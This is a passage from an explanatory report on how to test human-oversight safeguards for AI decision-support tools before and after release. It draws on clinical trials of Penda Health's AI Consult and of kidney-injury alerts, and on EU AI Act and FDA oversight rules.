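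A more specific rule would require vetting whenever a fixed target's record is older than a set limit, and the reviewer would have to confirm the building's current use from a source other than the target database. This would take analysts away from mobile targets, whose positions go out of date much faster. The Pentagon could limit the burden by applying the rule first to sites near civilians. It would also have to decide who can suspend the rule in an emergency, and a commander should not be able to suspend it just to get more targets by the next morning.

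## Testing safeguards before and after release

A safeguard such as Maven's new checks can miss the errors it was meant to catch, or delay correct decisions, even if its design looks sound. An organisation can find many of these faults before release, when mistakes harm nobody, and look for the rest while only some of its staff use the new software.

### What to count

Suppose the invented hospital wants to test a check that compares a child's weight with earlier measurements. Before it starts, it should decide what to count.

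| Measure | How to count it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that reach the patient | Reviewers examine a random sample of completed orders | Serious errors are rare, so small samples miss them |
| Flag precision | Reviewers judge a sample of flags | Reviewers who see the flag first may simply agree with it |
| Justified and mistaken overrides | Reviewers judge whether each override was right | The record may leave out what the doctor knew |
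| Time added | Compare time per order with and without the check | An average hides long waits |
| Correct actions delayed | Log every correct order that the check held up, and for how long | Staff rarely report these delays |
| Workarounds | Look for borrowed log-ins and values just inside the limit | Users have reason to hide them |

Clicks and satisfaction scores are much easier to collect, but they don't measure any of this. A click on "Accept" looks the same whether or not the doctor read the flag. Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies of AI advice, that ratings of trust don't show whether people rely on a system when they should. Counting how often people agree with the software doesn't show this either. If the software is right 95% of the time, a doctor who accepts everything will always agree with it and be right 95% of the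 time without judging a single case.

### Replaying past cases

The easiest test is to run the check on last year's records and count how many flags it would have raised and how many known errors it would have caught. The hospital should use each record as it stood when the doctor signed the order. If a nurse corrected a patient's weight from 33 kilograms to 15 the next day, the check will find nothing to flag in the corrected record. The hospital should also test on different months from the ones it used to set the threshold, or the results will look too good.

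A replay can't include errors that nobody noticed or show what a doctor would have done after seeing the flag. Small audits can also reassure people too much. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, released an early version of an AI tool called AI Consult in 2024, and its quality team later reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team found no unsafe advice. The true rate could still have been about 3%, by the rule of dividing three by the number of cases. If the tool advised on all of Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that would be 12,000 visits with unsafe advice.

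### Running the flags silently

In silent running, also called shadow mode, the software checks live decisions and logs its flags but doesn't show them to the user. The hospital learns how many flags a doctor would get in the busiest hour, and reviewers can estimate precision on current patients. The hospital can also find out whether the software is too slow, if someone measures response times. Penda discovered that AI Consult was too slow only after release, by watching clinicians at work. Many of them were using it at once, and its advice arrived too late to be useful. Engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds.

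Running flags silently also shows how often users correct a problem without help. Penda gave AI Consult to half its clinicians and ran it silently for the rest. In the first weeks, 35 to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a serious concern unresolved, so showing the alerts had made little difference. Without the silent group, Penda couldn't have known how many of the resolved concerns clinicians would have dealt with anyway.

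The drawback of running flags silently is that clinicians may miss a correct warning about a patient in immediate danger. Korom and colleagues describe a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate who died after a visit in the silent group. The software had logged several serious alerts that the clinician couldn't see. Nobody can know whether seeing them would have saved the patient. A hospital should keep the silent period short, and it could have a pharmacist monitor the most serious flags and intervene. The pharmacist would prevent some errors in the silent group, making the groups harder to compare, but the hospital can record each intervention and account for it in the analysis.

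### Planting known errors

In the next test, doctors work through realistic cases in which the testers have planted errors. The testers know how many errors they planted, so they can calculate the share that doctors catch, which is very hard to do in ordinary work.

Suppose that doctors using the new check catch 40 of 50 planted errors, or 80%. Another 50 errors would probably give a slightly different result. A standard method, the Wilson interval, gives a range for the true rate:

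(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share caught (0.8), n is the number of errors (50), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is roughly 67% to 89%. If the doctors had caught 160 of 200 errors, also 80%, the interval would be 74% to 85%.

The hospital also needs to know how many errors doctors catch without the check. If a second group catches 30 of 50 (60%), the difference is 20 percentage points, with an interval of about 2 to 36. The check probably helps, but the hospital can't tell whether it helps a little or a lot. These intervals are also calculated as if each result were independent. If five doctors each handled ten errors, one careless doctor could account for half of the misses, and the real uncertainty is larger.

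The test must also include correct orders, so that the hospital can see how often the check leads doctors to reject a good one. But with 50 errors among 250 orders, one in five is wrong, compared with one in 1,000 in the hospital's real work. Doctors who know they are being tested will also look harder. The 80% result is therefore probably better than the hospital will get on a normal day. The testers can also plant only the kinds of error they have thought of.

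A hospital should also test the safeguards with its own doctors, preferably during a busy shift, because 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. It could occasionally plant an error in the record of a fictitious patient, much as airport scanners insert images of weapons into pictures of real bags. The software must then stop any resulting order before a pharmacist spends time on it or a nurse gives the medicine to someone.

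### Releasing in stages

Only a live release shows whether the safeguard reduces errors in real work. If every ward gets the new check on the same day, any later change in error rates could have another cause, such as new staff or a flu season. The hospital can instead choose at random which wards get the check first and compare them with the wards still waiting for it.

Randomizing individual patients gives a more precise comparison. But a doctor who sees the flag for one child may start checking every child's weight, which would hide part of the flag's benefit. Randomizing doctors avoids most of this problem, though doctors on the same ward still talk to each other.

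Errors are so rare that even a large hospital needs months or years of data to test a safeguard. If one order in 1,000 is wrong, the hospital needs about 148,000 orders in each group, or three months of orders in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% fall in wrong orders. If one wrong order in 100 causes serious harm, detecting a 30% fall in serious harm would take almost 25 years. Researchers therefore often use a more frequent substitute, such as Adelman's count of orders that clinicians retract and then place for another patient.

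The hospital should also decide in advance who will watch for harm and what would make them stop the test. The Philadelphia trial of the warfarin hard stop ended early because its review board was watching for delayed treatment as well as dangerous prescriptions.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda and OpenAI compared clinicians with and without AI Consult between 30 January and 18 April 2025. The clinicians were clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship. Penda randomly assigned them to the two groups within each of 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 patient visits handled by 106 clinicians.

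OpenAI's GPT-4o checked the notes as the clinician typed and rated them by colour. A green tick meant no concern, and a yellow bell meant a moderate concern, which the clinician could open or ignore. Red opened a window that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing (a soft stop). Penda adjusted the thresholds for these alerts during testing because the model at first raised too many red alerts for missing details of a patient's history. Penda also had to add the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear.

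To measure errors, 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). For treatment errors, that is one fewer affected visit in every 14.

The typical visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. At 3.4 extra minutes a visit, clinicians spent about 48 extra minutes for each treatment error avoided. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the errors were, and most can't have been very serious. The figures imply that raters found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without the tool, yet only 4.3% of the patients in that group who answered a follow-up call said they were not feeling better. The share with the tool was 3.8%, a difference that could easily be due to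 chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the call.

The physicians judged written notes, and the tool prompted clinicians to write more, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. When language models rated the same kind of notes, the measured benefit was larger, with 19 to 22% fewer treatment errors. Korom and colleagues suggest that this could be because a language model was also assessing the notes during the visit. The physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, although random disagreement usually makes a real difference harder to see.

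In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only about 4% and could have been due to chance. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the clinicians, and told each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, but stayed at about 40% in the silent group. The study therefore tested the software together with a campaign to get clinicians to use it, so a hospital that installs only the software should expect a smaller benefit.

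Penda would have learned little of this from the popularity figures. All 36 clinicians who answered a survey said that AI Consult improved their care, but 21 others with access to it didn't answer. Clinicians gave a thumbs-up to 94.5% of the responses they rated, but they rated only one response in eight. Patients' behaviour was misleading too. They were less likely to seek care elsewhere after receiving an inappropriate medicine (7.9%) than after receiving only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had come expecting medicine.

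OpenAI funded the study, helped with the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the notes. A later trial of almost the same tool is more independent. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in 2026, lists no authors from OpenAI, though three of its authors work for Penda. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* names Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research as a supporter.

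This trial randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. Its main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment changed the direction of the result because the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, for example, had 585 patients without the tool and 90 with it.

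The trial can't rule out a modest benefit. Detecting one in rare events such as deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial. As in the first study, the notes improved, and experts were more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. But there was no measurable change in the correct use of antibiotics for fever or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition. The typical consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, so the long delays of the first study did not recur. This time there were no extra incentives to use the tool, which may have reduced both its benefit and the time it took.

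Individual successes can give a very different impression from the trial. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had caught a child's illness that she would have missed on any other day, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Her account is good evidence that the tool can catch a serious error, but not of how often it does. A tool that did so once in several thousand visits would hardly change the trial's result.

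### Kidney alerts in six American hospitals

An alert can also do harm that nobody predicted. Software can detect acute kidney injury (AKI), a sudden loss of kidney function, from blood tests. Wilson, Martin and colleagues tested whether alerting clinicians to it helped patients at six hospitals of the Yale New Haven Health System (*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, 2021). The US National Institutes of Health funded the trial, according to NephJC, an online journal club for kidney specialists. The software randomly assigned 6,030 patients to an alert or to usual care (*Randomized trial of AKI alerts in hospitalized patients*, 2020).

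With the alerts, clinicians ordered more urine tests, and measured kidney function and recorded acute kidney injury more often. But within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with alerts had got worse, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% of those without, according to the summary in the NHS's *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*. The confidence interval for the relative risk ran from 7% lower with alerts to 13% higher.

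Physician's Weekly reports that at the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those without. If the alerts caused the whole difference, they led to one additional death for every 14 patients with alerts. This comparison covers only part of the trial, and researchers who compare enough subgroups will eventually find a difference by chance, but the gap is too large to ignore. Wilson wondered whether clinicians had given too much intravenous fluid or become distracted, but said in Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021) that there was no single clear cause.

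This alert would have looked successful if judged only by tests and diagnoses, and harmless if judged only by the average across all six sites. Anyone releasing a safeguard at several sites should therefore check deaths and other serious outcomes at each kind of site. A bad result at one kind of site is a reason to pause the release there and investigate.

Wilson's group went on to test alerts about specific medicines, which at least show the doctor what to reconsider (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023, *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*). Other researchers combined a kidney alert with recommended care steps in a trial of 2,208 patients (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*). They found that this changed care but did not improve kidney function or other outcomes.

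*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Kidney alerts were associated with less worsening of the injury and more dialysis, but not with fewer deaths. The evidence gives a hospital little reason to expect a kidney alert to save lives, though it doesn't show that these alerts are generally dangerous.

### Reviewing overrides

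After release, reviewers should regularly examine a random sample of flags and what users did about them. They should judge each order before they see the flag or the user's response, since either could sway them.

The second Nairobi trial included a review of this kind. An expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Even if that included all 195 cases in which the clinician followed the advice fully, 521 of the other 805 responses (65%) were unjustified. Agweyu and colleagues could not have found this problem from the override rate alone.

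The panel worked from the records, so it may have been too harsh. A clinician might have ignored advice to prescribe a medicine because the pharmacy had run out or the patient couldn't afford it. Reviewers can ask about a few cases while the clinician still remembers them. They should also find out whether the clinician missed the flag, disagreed with it, or agreed but couldn't act, because each needs a different remedy.

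An organisation should be careful about turning these results into targets. When Penda showed clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved, it encouraged them to clear the alerts, including the few with bad advice. Clinicians could also clear an alert by rewording their notes. Showing clinicians which of their overrides were mistaken would reward good judgement instead of obedience, but it would take far more of the reviewers' time.

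### Retiring flags

Each flag should have a date on which someone reviews data on its performance and decides whether to keep it. In Penda's first study, physicians found treatment errors in 68% of the visits that ended with a red alert about treatment, compared with 34% of those that ended with a green tick. For alerts about diagnostic tests, the figures were 29% for red and 31% for green, so a red alert was of almost no use in identifying errors. The red figure is imprecise, with an interval of 20% to 41%, but alerts like these need repair or removal unless further data show that they work.

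To test a removal, the hospital can switch the flag off for a random half of its doctors while the software continues to log it silently. If these doctors correct as many of the logged errors as the others do, the flag isn't needed, perhaps because doctors have already learned from it. In the first Nairobi study, the share of visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts, and did not fall in the silent group. But such habits may fade, and new staff never had them, so the hospital should keep the silent log for some months after removing the flag. This test doesn't work for a flag against a rare disaster, because the hospital may not see a case during the test.

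### What regulators ask for

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, including some used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

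Awareness is a weak requirement. Students in Skitka's study who had to verify each directive still followed more than half of the wrong ones, and a provider could arguably satisfy the requirement with a training page. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button, but testers have to plant errors and observe the overseers to learn whether they would press it in time.

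For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these uses could lead to an arrest or a deportation. The article does not specify whether the second person may see the first person's answer, so an organisation that wants independent checks has to set that rule itself.

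These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products other EU safety laws already cover. The National Law Review gives the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

In the United States, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software for health professionals the Food and Drug Administration regulates as a medical device. The guidance isn't binding. Software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets four criteria:

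- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns such as heart tracings.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as treatment guidelines.
- It supports or recommends a decision instead of directing one.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

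The last criterion is the most relevant to designing safeguards. In the current version, dated 29 January, the FDA (2026) recommends that the software show missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs and describe how its developers tested it. In some cases, developers may also need to test whether users can actually review the recommendation.

Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet this criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review its recommendation. The FDA adds that urgency increases automation bias. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device, while a warning about low potassium when a doctor prescribes the heart medicine digoxin need not be. According to a National Law Review commentary on the version of 6 January, the FDA moved most of its language about urgency from the third criterion to the fourth. Software must meet all four criteria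 to avoid being classed as a device, so an urgent alarm remains a device despite this change.

The cross-check for a child's weight would probably fall outside the FDA's definition of a device, as most drug interaction warnings do. If so, the hospital can't assume a regulator has examined the check, so it has to test the check or ask the vendor for results from a similar hospital.
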